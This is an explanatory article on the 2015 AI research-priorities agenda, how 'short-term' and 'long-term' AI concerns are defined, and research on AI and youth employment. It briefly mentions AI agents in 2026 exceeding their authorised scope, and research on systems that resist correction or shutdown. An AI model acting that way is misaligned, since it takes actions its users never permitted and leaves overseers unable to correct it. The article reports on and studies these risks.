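# Short-term and long-term research priorities for AI: the 2015 agenda and the arguments over it

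## Where the 2015 agenda came from

In January 2015 the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the physicist Max Tegmark and Daniel Dewey, a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, drafted a list of research topics meant to keep artificial intelligence (AI) "robust and beneficial". By "robust" they meant that a system reliably behaves as intended, including in conditions its designers did not foresee. More than 8,000 people signed an open letter supporting such research. The final version, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, appeared in *AI Magazine* on 31 December 2015.

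The agenda's short-term half deals with the economic, legal and technical problems of AI systems that were in use or nearly in use in 2015. Its long-term half deals with systems that might come to outperform people at most mental work, whenever that happens. Researchers have argued ever since about how much effort each half deserves, and some doubt that time is a good way to divide the work.

### Agents, learning and general AI

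In AI research, an agent is a system that perceives an environment and acts in it, such as a self-driving car or a program that trades shares. Russell and colleagues tied intelligence to the ability to make good decisions, plans or inferences. By that definition, a system can be highly intelligent without being conscious or resembling a person in any other way.

Programmers can write the rules that an agent follows. In machine learning, they instead write a procedure that adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs fit many examples, such as labelled photographs. Reinforcement learning is a variant that uses a numerical reward in place of the examples. The system tries actions and comes to favour those that earned more reward. Designers choose the data or the reward, but nobody writes the resulting behaviour directly, and it can surprise them.

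A narrow AI system handles one kind of task. General AI would learn from experience about as broadly as a person does, and superintelligence usually means a system far better than people at nearly all mental work. The statistician I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that machines able to design better machines might set off an "intelligence explosion", a run of rapid, sustained self-improvement.

AI systems in 2015 were limited to particular tasks. Russell and colleagues listed successes in speech recognition, image classification, self-driving vehicles, machine translation, walking robots and question answering, which they called "component tasks". Computers could already beat people at chess, and researchers who applied for funding that year also cited programs that had learned to play Atari video games. Those Atari programs could not do unrelated tasks such as translating a sentence.

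### The AAAI panel and the One Hundred Year Study

The field's professional society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), had taken up the long-term question six years earlier. Its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, convened a panel in 2008 and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's page on the panel lists 25 members, whose task included responding to fears that people might lose control of intelligent machines. Most of them met at Asilomar in California on 21 and 22 February 2009. The chairs chose the site partly because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the dangers of recombinant DNA. But they thought the two situations were different, because the biologists had met during a moratorium on a fast-moving technique, whereas AI researchers openly described their own progress as somewhat disappointing.

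Horvitz and Selman (2009) reported in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that the panel's members were sceptical of an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and any large-scale loss of control. They still wanted more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems, and some asked for a better definition of an intelligence explosion. The subgroup on these questions also proposed telling the public that radical outcomes were unlikely, and turning attention back to "actionable, shorter-term challenges". Another subgroup worked on those challenges and a third on ethics and law, so the division between short-term and long-term questions was in place well before 2015.

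Russell and colleagues later quoted the panel in the long-term half of their agenda. They kept its scepticism about an intelligence explosion and its call for more research, but replaced its doubts about loss of control with an ellipsis and left out its advice to concentrate on the shorter term. The panel therefore supports the long-term half less strongly than the quotation suggests.

Horvitz went on to found a standing version of the exercise at Stanford University, the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, which began in December 2014. His founding memorandum, *Reflections and Framing* (2014), traces the study to the AAAI panel. Horvitz wrote in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that the study's endowment is to last "for as long as Stanford exists". One of the study's topics is loss of control of AI systems. Horvitz asked whether this is possible,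 how it might arise, and what research would help.

In March 2025, AAAI published a new report on the future of the field, led by Francesca Rossi and covering 17 topics. AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025) presented an accompanying video panel in which Horvitz and Russell discussed general AI. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* highlighted the report's scepticism about current approaches to general AI. This doubt is narrower than the one in 2009, because it concerns current methods and leaves open whether others would succeed.

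### Warnings, a private conference and an open letter

Public concern rose sharply in 2014. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about how a machine much more capable than people might pursue a goal in ways nobody could correct. The physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk had both said publicly that superhuman AI could bring enormous benefits but could also end the human race. Fortune (2015) later included Bill Gates among those who were worried. Hawking and Musk sat on the scientific advisory board of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Tegmark, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and three others had set up in March 2014 to reduce large-scale risks from technology.

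The institute brought the two sides of the subject together in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. It admitted no journalists, and participants could not share one another's remarks without permission. The community around the website LessWrong, which had discussed risks from AI for years, learned of the meeting only afterwards. A post there, *Slides online from The Future of AI*, welcomed it as a sign that such concerns were "going mainstream".

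The programme, in the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), had four main sessions. Economists and others discussed jobs and growth. Demis Hassabis of the AI company DeepMind spoke in a session on how and when researchers might create human-level AI. Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk spoke under the heading "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?". Lawyers and philosophers took the last morning, on autonomous systems and the law. The Future of Humanity Institute, much of whose staff attended, described the subject as "short and long-term issues in AI's impact on society". Parts of the programme passed almost directly into the agenda, including a joke that car makers who halved traffic deaths would receive thousands of lawsuits and no thank-you notes. (The annual death toll in the joke rose from 32,000 to roughly 40,000 on the way.)

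The open letter became public on 12 January with more than 150 signatures. In *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2015), Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directed a Cambridge centre on existential risk, presented the letter as a follow-up to the conference. The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* contains the full text, which is four paragraphs long. The signatories praised recent progress, called the end of disease and poverty a conceivable benefit, and recommended more research to avoid "potential pitfalls". Their central demand was that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The letter does not contain the words superintelligence or extinction, or mention losing control. The signatories offered the attached agenda as a set of examples of research topics.

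This wording had to suit people who disagreed, and Tegmark circulated the letter in the hope of finding common ground between them. Bostrom signed, and so did Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studied how to make superintelligent systems safe. The heads of large industrial laboratories and academic leaders with no record of raising alarms about AI also signed, among them Yann LeCun of Facebook, Geoffrey Hinton and Peter Norvig of Google, and at least eight members of the sceptical AAAI panel. One of those eight, Oren Etzioni, chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, thought that press coverage of the supposed dangers was maligning the field. He told Inverse that Musk used "literally religious imagery to attack and impugn the field". He was milder about Bostrom, and said that investigating long-term questions had merit if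 done in rational terms and on rational timescales.

Two time horizons made the common ground possible. A signatory who expected no superintelligence could support the short-term half, since work on liability for self-driving cars or on software security requires no view about the distant future. The argument for the long-term half was conditional. Russell and colleagues wrote that if there is a non-negligible probability that researchers will build very capable general systems in the foreseeable future, some extra research is worthwhile now, and they compared its modest cost to home insurance. Someone who thought the probability was low could accept that too. Such broad agreement meant leaving the main disagreement unresolved. A signature is poor evidence of what a person believed about superintelligence, or of how they would have split a budget between the halves. Etzioni soon argued in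 print that experts did not regard superintelligent AI as a threat, and MIT Technology Review published a rebuttal, *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*.

### What the agenda contains

The short-term half covers economics, law and ethics, and computer science. Russell and colleagues grouped the computer science research under four headings, according to how a system can fail, and used the same headings for the long term.

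| Area or heading | Short-term half | Long-term half |
|---|---|---|
| Economic impact | Forecasts of automation, market disruption, policy, better economic measures | No heading |
| Law and ethics | Liability, machine ethics, autonomous weapons, privacy, professional ethics | No heading |
| Verification | Proofs that a system such as a self-driving car meets formal constraints | Proofs about systems that modify or improve themselves |
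| Validity | Choosing the right requirements for each application | Systems that learn human values; how learned concepts carry over to new situations |
| Security | Bugs, malware, intrusion, AI in cyber-attacks | The same, plus containing a system that may itself misbehave |
| Control | Handover between an automated vehicle and a person | Systems that do not resist correction or shutdown; intelligence explosion |

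Verification means proving that if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then an agent's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. Validity concerns what can go wrong despite that proof, either because φ is false in the real world or because ψ was a bad requirement. Russell and colleagues used an example from Russell and Norvig's textbook, in which a robot vacuum cleaner is told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can also empty its container, it will repeatedly dump and clean up the same dirt. This satisfies the requirement, but the requirement should have been a clean floor. No proof can catch this mistake, because nobody has a separate formal definition of "desirable" to check ψ against.

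Security means preventing deliberate manipulation by unauthorised parties. Control means that people can still intervene after a system has begun to operate.

The short-term half of the agenda covers economics and law, but the long-term half has no counterpart to either. Russell and colleagues treated the long-term problem as mainly technical, with some forecasting at the end. Their questions about who gains, who loses and who is liable concern only near-term AI.

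The published agenda closely follows the draft by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (23 January 2015), and most of the changes are small. They cut some technical suggestions, such as particular methods for modelling ethical reasoning, but made larger changes on autonomous weapons. In the draft, they asked how armed forces could integrate such weapons so that responsibility and liability would "be distributed". In the published text, responsibility must "remain associated with specific human actors". They also added a question about whether oppressors or terrorists would favour these weapons.

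The draft also ends differently. It closes with the hope that AI will be "aligned with human interests", while the published version ends with a protest against critics who had called the agenda "anti-AI" and a statement that AI researchers have a duty to make the technology's impact beneficial. Critics were making that charge at the time. A week before the publication date, Russell and Tegmark answered an attack from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, in *Think tank dismisses leading AI researchers as Luddites* (2015).

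### The grants of 2015

Within days of the letter, Musk pledged $10 million to the Future of Life Institute and gave the signatures as his reason: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important." The quotation comes from Kumar's *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (2015), which announced the winners on 1 July. The Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, added $1,186,000. According to its *Future of Life Institute grant*, the institute had originally planned to award about $6 million in this first round. Dewey, one of the three people who wrote the agenda, was also closely involved in running the call for proposals, according to a later review by Open Philanthropy (2017).

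Nearly 300 applicants competed for grants from the Future of Life Institute. The institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* lists 37 winning teams, which were to share about $7 million over up to three years. The institute reserved another $4 million for whichever areas proved most promising. Its later summary, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, puts the first round at $6.5 million, perhaps because the earlier figure was a plan.

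The institute grouped the grants by type (research projects, a centre, conferences and education), not by time horizon, so only the project summaries can be used to divide them into short-term and long-term work. Several projects clearly belong to the short-term half of the agenda. Michael Webb of Stanford studied the economic effects of AI, Peter Asaro studied legal liability for autonomous systems, and Moshe Vardi of Rice University received $69,000 for a meeting on the future of work. The Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* reported that Heather Roff's project on human control of weapons received $136,000.

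Other projects would make little sense unless AI could become much more capable. Benja Fallenstein of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed toy models of an agent with no incentive to resist its programmers' corrections. Seth Baum planned to map the routes to superintelligence with fault trees, diagrams that engineers use to trace how a failure could happen. Grace, who ran the forecasting project AI Impacts, reported in *New funding for AI Impacts* (2015) that it had received $49,310.

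By far the largest award with a published purpose of its own was $1.5 million, more than a fifth of the round, for a policy research centre at Oxford and Cambridge under Bostrom. Its concerns covered both halves of the agenda, including misuse by irresponsible governments and the "unprecedented capability of the technology itself". Some technical work also covered both. Owain Evans proposed algorithms that infer what people want from their choices, allowing for procrastination and bad planning. He planned to test them on everyday data and to ask whether the approach could ever capture all human values.

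One grant funded Owen Cotton-Barratt's project to model how safety research should be spread over different time horizons. He reasoned that superintelligent systems were probably many years away and would not share the architectures of 2015, which favoured building up the field's capacity for the long term. He also saw two reasons to work on nearer problems. The first was that people are "near-sighted" and better at answering questions close at hand. The second was that work on near problems has to happen now or not at all, while more people can join work on distant ones later.

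## What "short-term" and "long-term" mean

Russell and colleagues did not define "short-term", so readers have to infer its meaning from their examples, such as self-driving cars and automated trading. They tied the long-term half of the agenda to the possible arrival of systems that learn from experience with human-like breadth and surpass people in most cognitive tasks. They described what these systems could do but gave no date for their arrival, and their phrase "the foreseeable future" could mean ten years or sixty.

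Research on a "long-term" topic can therefore be needed soon. The long-term topics start to matter when AI becomes very capable, and if that happens in 2030, researchers need the answers by then. Conversely, liability for self-driving cars is a short-term topic, but courts may still be arguing about it in 2050.

The agenda's boundary also depends on capability, so it stays where it is until AI improves. A boundary set at twenty years away would have to move every year. But people can disagree about whether AI has crossed the agenda's boundary, because Russell and colleagues did not specify which cognitive tasks count, or how many make up "most" of them. A system that is far better than people at mathematics but unreliable at office work could fall on either side.

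### The four dimensions of Prunkl and Whittlestone

Other writers drew the line elsewhere, usually with the words "near-term" and "long-term". Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, sorted AI experts into "presentists" and "futurists" by the kind of AI they thought deserved attention. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, compared Baum's definitions with those in Miles Brundage's 2017 guide to working in AI policy, a 2019 article by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, and *Artificial Intelligence in Strategic Context* by Parson, Re and colleagues (2019). They concluded that the two terms mix four dimensions.

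| Dimension | Question | Example of "near-term" | Example of "long-term" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How advanced are the AI systems? | Baum: "existing and near-term AI" | Brundage: issues that arise only, or much more, once AI is far more advanced |
| Impacts | How far off are the effects on society? | Brundage: issues society is "grappling with today" | Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh: "longer-term concerns and opportunities" |
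| Certainty | How well do people understand the issue? | Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh: challenges with "fairly clear players and parameters" | Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh: concerns that are "less certain" |
| Extremity | How large and severe are the effects? | None | Parson and colleagues: "existential risks of extreme AI advances" |

Several of these writers used a different dimension to define each term. Brundage defined near-term issues by when society meets them and long-term issues by how advanced the AI is. A problem that people already face and that will become much worse as AI improves therefore fits both categories. Parson and colleagues wrote that immediacy was the main difference between the two bodies of research, but then described the second by how extreme its risks are. The empty cell in the table shows that none of these writers defined near-term problems as mild ones.

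Authors can disagree about which category a topic belongs in. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh listed wide-scale loss of jobs as a long-term issue, whereas Russell and colleagues put the automation of jobs in the short-term half of their agenda. Of the four dimensions, the agenda's long-term condition mainly concerns capabilities. It also touches on extremity, since Russell and colleagues expected such systems to have a "major impact on society", but it leaves the timing of that impact open.

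Prunkl and Whittlestone treated capabilities and impacts as two literal readings of "short-term" and "long-term". They thought certainty and extremity had more to do with why people choose a topic. Some researchers want problems they can already observe and measure, while others want the problems with the highest stakes, which often involve more speculation. Prunkl and Whittlestone suggested that this tension may be a central cause of the split between the two communities.

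All four dimensions are matters of degree. Prunkl and Whittlestone plotted research groups on the first two. They placed the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of existing systems, in the corner for current AI and immediate impacts. Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI concentrated on distant impacts but considered both current and advanced systems. Prunkl and Whittlestone put most of their own research in the corner for distant impacts of fairly current AI, which they said other researchers had neglected.

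Their "impacts" dimension still combines effects that start far in the future with effects that start now and last. Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, focused on the second kind. They counted an impact as long-term if many future generations would feel it, and suggested a rough threshold of 100 years after the decision to develop or deploy a technology. Such an impact might be a change in the probability of a global catastrophe or human extinction, a totalitarian regime that AI helps to keep in power, or a lasting improvement such as the end of all disease. Some of these effects could come from AI already in use.

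*Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society* (Baum 2020) listed six dimensions, including urgency. Prunkl and Whittlestone did not include urgency in their four, although anyone deciding what to study first needs to know how urgent each issue is. Baum defined near-term AI by feasibility, as AI that exists or that developers have a clear path to building, and long-term AI by capability, as AI with at least human-level general intelligence. He pointed out that these definitions do not always match calendar time. The American B-52H bomber dates from the 1960s and is due to fly through the 2050s, so targeting software installed today could be "near-term AI" that remains in service for decades. Long-term AI might arrive within 25 years. Under Baum's definitions, a system that already exists and has human-level general intelligence would be both near-term and long-term.

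### What the two labels hide

One of Prunkl and Whittlestone's two complaints about sorting research into two clusters was that it loses information about why people work on what they do. One researcher might study current AI because they believe people alive today should be helped first, another because advanced AI seems too hard to predict, and a third because today's problems seem as serious as any that could follow. News that AI was advancing quickly would give the second researcher a reason to change topic, but might not give the first one. People who prioritise advanced AI also disagree among themselves about why its risks matter and what work could reduce them.

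The other complaint was that the labels lead the two sides to misread each other. Prunkl and Whittlestone gave the example of Oren Etzioni, who answered Nick Bostrom by citing experts' doubts that superintelligence would come soon, although Bostrom's argument did not depend on when it would come. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought the two men really disagreed about how important the problem was and whether anyone could make progress on it now.

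One exchange is weak evidence that such misreadings are common. In academic papers, people more often ignore the other side than misread it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, examined 3,555 papers from AI ethics and AI safety, two fields that correspond only roughly to the short and long term. Using scores assigned by a language model, they classed 95.4% of the papers as not engaging substantively with the other field, and only 32 papers as openly hostile to it. They compared the model's scores with their own for 272 papers, and agreement was modest until they had read the model's reasons and revised some of their judgements. The exact percentages are therefore less reliable than the overall pattern.

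### Four hard cases

The labels work well when a problem falls at the same end of all four dimensions. A self-driving car crash involves existing technology, an immediate harm, a well-understood problem and a limited number of victims. In 2015, proofs about a system that repeatedly redesigns itself were at the opposite end of each dimension. The following cases are harder to classify, and several of the entries are judgement calls.

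| Case | Capabilities | Impacts | Certainty | Extremity | Place in the 2015 agenda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A biased decision system that affects inequality for generations | Existing | Start now and persist | High for the bias, low for its persistence | Large, perhaps recoverable | No item of its own; inequality is short-term |
| A ban on autonomous weapons | Existing or slightly better | Immediate, with a lasting precedent | Mixed | Serious; catastrophic only indirectly | Short-term |
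| Slow erosion of institutions by many small harms | Existing | Already under way and cumulative | Higher for single harms than for the total | Disputed, up to existential | No item |
| An AI agent of 2026 that exceeds its authorised scope | Existing | Immediate | High for the behaviour, low for where it leads | Limited to extreme, depending on the agent | Mostly long-term |

Suppose a lender's software wrongly rejects applicants from one ethnic group. Fewer of them buy homes, and their children inherit less. Most people would call this a near-term problem, because the software is ordinary and the first harm is immediate. Yet Prunkl and Whittlestone asked whether such injustices could have irreversible effects on inequality. Jonathan Welburn, on an expert panel at the American research organisation RAND, worried about a future in which the owners of AI hold nearly all wealth and decision-making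 power. He did not expect this to be permanent, but thought it could bring "generations of harm". Treating the lending software as a near-term problem directs attention to its error rate, which is easy to measure. The effect on the applicants' grandchildren is much harder to study, and researchers who work on long-term AI are unlikely to take it up because the software is not advanced.

A policy such as a ban on autonomous weapons can count as short-term or long-term, depending on which of its effects one considers. Russell and colleagues placed it in the short-term half of their agenda, and asked whether anyone could define autonomy precisely enough for a ban and then enforce it. Clarke and Whittlestone found it hard to imagine such weapons causing a global catastrophe directly, but thought their spread would raise the risk of one, for instance if automated border patrols accidentally fired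 at each other and started a war. They also expected successful regulation of these weapons to serve as a trial run for governing advanced AI.

How long its influence lasted would depend on whether the ban survived a war. Baum cited Larry Schuette of the US Office of Naval Research, who compared autonomous weapons to submarines. The United States opposed unrestricted submarine warfare in the 1920s and 1930s but dropped its opposition immediately after the attack on Pearl Harbor.

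The erosion of institutions has no single starting event. Benjamin Boudreaux, another member of the RAND panel, described AI as a possible "slow-moving catastrophe", in which many harms gradually weaken the institutions people depend on. His examples included distrust of elections, damage to journalism and worsening inequality. He saw these as continuations of existing trends and did not think they required general AI. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) offers a related hypothesis that already documented effects of AI could make other existential risks more likely by changing who holds power and how secure information is.

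In this case, there is evidence for some of the separate harms, but much less for the claim that they will add up to a disaster. When RAND asked its five panellists whether AI posed an existential risk, two said yes, two said no and one was unsure. Part of the disagreement was about what counts as an existential risk. Boudreaux included a future in which people survive but no longer lead meaningful lives, while Welburn answered no because he thought humanity could recover. The division into short-term and long-term fails badly here, because the systems already exist and the feared outcome is as extreme as any in the long-term literature.

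The last case is an AI agent that carries out computer tasks for its user and goes beyond what it has permission to do, as happened in several incidents in 2026. The agenda's short-term topics mainly cover outside attackers and human control of vehicles and weapons. Its long-term topics include containing a system that may itself misbehave, and studying agents that seek information or freedom of action because these are useful for almost any task. Some incidents might belong under short-term validity, if the cause was a badly written instruction. For the others, the most relevant research is labelled "long-term", even though the harm is immediate and operators need the results now.

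### The neglected medium term

Some writers added a third category in response to these difficulties. Parson and colleagues chose to work in what they saw as a wide gap between research on current applications and research on existential risk. They defined the medium term mainly by the scale on which people use AI. Present systems mostly support or replace decisions that a person or organisation already makes. In the medium term, AI might coordinate economic activity on a larger scale than any company, or take over parts of government, while people still largely controlled its development and use. This would change who holds power even without superintelligence.

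The University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’* recommends looking 5 to 15 years ahead because of the Collingridge dilemma. The effects of a technology are hard to predict while it is young, but by the time they are visible it is often too late to change them. Work on near-term issues tends to come late. For example, concern about algorithmic bias spread after publicity about racial bias in software that rated prisoners for parole. Work on human-level AI is often too abstract to guide present decisions. An intermediate period might be close enough to predict and far enough away to influence.

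Baum asked whether presentists and futurists both had reason to care about the medium term, or whether it was a "dead zone", too uncertain for presentists and too unimportant for futurists. He found that institutions made the best case for a shared interest, because they last. The permanent members of the UN Security Council still reflect the outcome of the Second World War, and rules for AI written in the near term could likewise still be in force when much more capable systems arrive. His findings on cooperation between AI developers were ambiguous. For companies, he thought much depended on whether research towards general AI would be profitable in the short term. Baum reasoned from the two groups' values and did not survey their members, so his argument establishes only what they might have reason to care about.

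A third, "medium-term" category helps with autonomous weapons, whose effects change as the technology improves. It is less useful for biased lending or the erosion of institutions, where current AI has distant effects. Calling these cases "medium-term" would hide that gap in time, which makes them difficult. If people define the category by a span of years, it also goes out of date. In 2020, Prunkl and Whittlestone suggested studying what different sectors might look like in 5 to 10 years, a period that began in 2025.

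### The case for keeping the distinction

The two terms are short, and most people who work on AI policy roughly understand them. Describing every project on four scales would be tedious, and many projects would get the same label on all four. Prunkl and Whittlestone accepted that researchers have different priorities and that acknowledging this is useful. They recommended that people who use the terms specify whether they mean capabilities or impacts and explain the beliefs behind their choice of topic, but they did not ask anyone to abandon the terms.

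The distinction also follows differences in what people study. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that AI ethics papers concentrated on harms that had already occurred, such as racial disparities and the misuse of facial recognition, while AI safety papers more often looked ahead to risks from what AI could do. Only safety papers discussed what the world might be like after general AI arrives. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) studied 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics.

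Neither study measured time horizons directly, however, and much safety research deals with problems in existing systems. The safety papers Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh reviewed covered software bugs, hidden backdoors and failures on unfamiliar data, all of which would fit the agenda's short-term half. The studies are good evidence that researchers form two groups, but weaker evidence that time separates them. The groups are also less separate than the collaboration figure suggests. Fewer than a tenth of the papers Roytburg and Miller sorted by keyword contained terms from both fields, but 51% of authors with at least two papers had used terms from both.

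## Economic effects

The short-term half of the 2015 agenda begins with economics. Russell and colleagues asked when machines would take over various jobs, and in what order. They also asked which other markets AI might disrupt, which policies could limit the harm, and whether gross domestic product (GDP) would remain a sound guide for policy. Michael Osborne and the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, both thanked in the agenda for their comments, have shaped research on the first question. Osborne co-wrote the job forecast that the agenda cites, and Brynjolfsson has since led a widely discussed study of AI and young workers.

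### The forecast of 2013

Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, both at Oxford, published *The Future of Employment* in September 2013. They estimated that 47% of US employment was at high risk of computerisation, perhaps within "a decade or two".

Frey and Osborne began with O\*NET, a US government database that describes what people do in each occupation. At a workshop in Oxford, they and a group of machine-learning researchers read the descriptions of 70 occupations and marked each as automatable or not, choosing only occupations they felt confident about. They then picked nine O\*NET ratings for abilities they thought would be hard to automate, such as manual dexterity, originality and persuasion. They trained a statistical model on these ratings and the 70 judgements, and used it to estimate the probability of automation for each of 702 occupations. Their figure of 47% is the share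 of US workers in occupations that scored above 0.7, which they classed as high risk.

Frey and Osborne therefore used the model to extend the workshop's opinions to occupations that the workshop had not discussed. They also estimated only what technology might be able to do, not how many jobs would disappear, which also depends on wages, regulation and the price of the machines.

Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, objected that people with the same job title do different tasks. Frey and Osborne had given bookkeeping clerks a 98% probability of automation, yet only about a quarter of them worked without group work or face-to-face contact. When Arntz and colleagues used survey data on individual workers' tasks, the estimated share of US jobs at high risk fell from 47% to 9%. Both estimates start from the same expert judgements, so the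 difference shows how much the result depends on whether researchers assess occupations or tasks.

The first of Frey and Osborne's two decades ended in 2023, with more Americans in work than in 2013. This does not refute their estimate, which covered only what could technically be automated. Their predicted order of automation has held up less well. They expected transport, production and office work to be automated first, and work that needs creative or social intelligence later. They gave heavy lorry drivers a 79% probability of being automated and application software developers about 4%. Ten years later, people still drove nearly all lorries, while software development was among the occupations most exposed to AI.

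A large language model learns from huge amounts of text to predict how a passage continues, and can then write prose or computer code. OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on such a model, in November 2022. Most of the recent studies of AI and jobs compare what happened before and after that month.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied monthly payroll records from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. Their main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time US workers a month, at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by "exposure", an estimate of how susceptible an occupation's tasks are to automation by a language model.

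Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of widespread job losses. The decline among young workers came mainly from reduced hiring, and departures did not rise. Base pay followed similar trends in more and less exposed jobs.

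They also used an index from the AI company Anthropic, which separates conversations where its model Claude does a task for the user from those where it helps the user do it. Young people's employment fell in occupations where Claude mostly did the task. It did not fall in the same way where Claude mostly helped, although the results for this group were less clear in later editions of the index. A possible explanation is that language models are good at knowledge that people write down and teach, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer, and weaker at what people learn from years of practice.

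Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap. Three of their own checks give reasons for caution:

- **Education.** In a sample of firms that goes back to 2018, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. After an adjustment for the share of graduates in each occupation, the difference was 9 points.
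- **Earlier trends.** Exposed occupations had boomed during the pandemic. Of the 30-point relative fall since mid-2020, about 13 points only reversed that boom.
- **Other data.** From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was 13 points in the ADP sample but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and the smaller figure was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

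The last of these matters most when applying the 19% to the whole country, because ADP's clients in the sample are larger than typical firms and employ more people in exposed occupations. Government payroll records show a similar pattern, however. Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, found that higher exposure was associated with lower early-career employment and fewer hires in most sectors of the US economy, and also found some evidence that trends had shifted earlier, around the start of the pandemic.

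Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for signs that AI had raised unemployment among new graduates. They used the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey behind the official US unemployment rate, and focused on June, July and August, when new graduates enter the market and their unemployment is nearly two percentage points higher than in the rest of the year. Unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 did not jump in the summer of 2026 compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Fairlie and Wu also tried a broader measure that included graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking. This rate was almost two points higher, but it also showed no significant increase.

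### Remote work as a rival explanation

Many of the jobs that a language model can help with can also be done from home. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, argued that earlier studies had confused the effects of AI with those of remote work. They examined 243 million new hires and 407 million online job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. When they accounted for remote work, the link between AI exposure and the decline in junior hiring became much weaker.

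Remote work could plausibly hurt beginners because managers find it harder to train and mentor people they rarely meet. According to The Daily Upside, researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York attributed 64% of the rise in young graduates' unemployment since the pandemic to remote work. The timing also supports this explanation. The Harvard economist David Deming told OPB, in *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), that junior hiring began to decline about six months before ChatGPT existed.

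An early start rules out ChatGPT as the original cause, but it doesn't explain why the gap kept widening until mid-2026, long after the pandemic boom in exposed jobs had reversed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested remote work as an explanation in the ADP data, using Lambert and Schindler's measure of it, and the gap shrank only from 18 points to 15. They also found slower growth in exposed occupations that people cannot do from home, such as bank tellers and receptionists. When they copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the share of juniors among new hires. Differences in data therefore seem to explain much of the disagreement between the two teams. Lambert and Schindler used social media profiles and job advertisements and classed people as junior by their role, whereas the ADP study used payroll records and classed people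 by age.

Remote work and AI may also act together. In Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, Deming suggested that the pandemic split junior office jobs into separate routine tasks that a computer could read. If so, some of the effect that a statistical model attributes to remote work could be an AI effect that remote work made possible.

### Why the studies can disagree

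Several of these findings can be true at once because they measure different outcomes. Suppose a graduate fails to find a programming job and becomes a restaurant manager. Employment in programming, an exposed occupation, is one lower than it would have been, but unemployment is unchanged. The ADP study would record this loss, but Fairlie and Wu's study would not.

The unemployment rate can also mislead because it leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. Economic Innovation Group's *AI and Young-adult Jobs* gives this as its main objection to comparing young graduates with other young people. Over the year it examined, an unusually large number of 22- to 25-year-olds without degrees had stopped looking, which made their unemployment rate look better than their prospects. Fairlie and Wu's broader measure removes part of this problem for graduates.

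Fairlie and Wu looked for a spike by comparing 2026 with the four previous years. A gap that has grown a little each year since 2022 would already be present in most of those years, so their method is better at detecting a sudden shock than a slow decline.

Researchers estimate workers' exposure to AI in several ways. Noahpinion's *AI and jobs, again* describes a 2025 study by Sarah Eckhardt and Nathan Goldschlag that used five measures. With three of them, the study found no difference in unemployment between more and less exposed workers, and with the other two it found a difference of 0.2 or 0.3 percentage points. But the ADP result held under five alternative measures, so the choice of measure cannot explain the whole dispute.

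Researchers cannot decide whether to adjust for education on statistical grounds alone. If graduates' jobs suffered after 2022 for a reason other than AI, such as poor schooling during the pandemic, researchers should adjust for education, and the smaller estimate is the better one. If AI harms graduates' jobs because those jobs rely on book learning, the adjustment removes part of the effect researchers want to measure.

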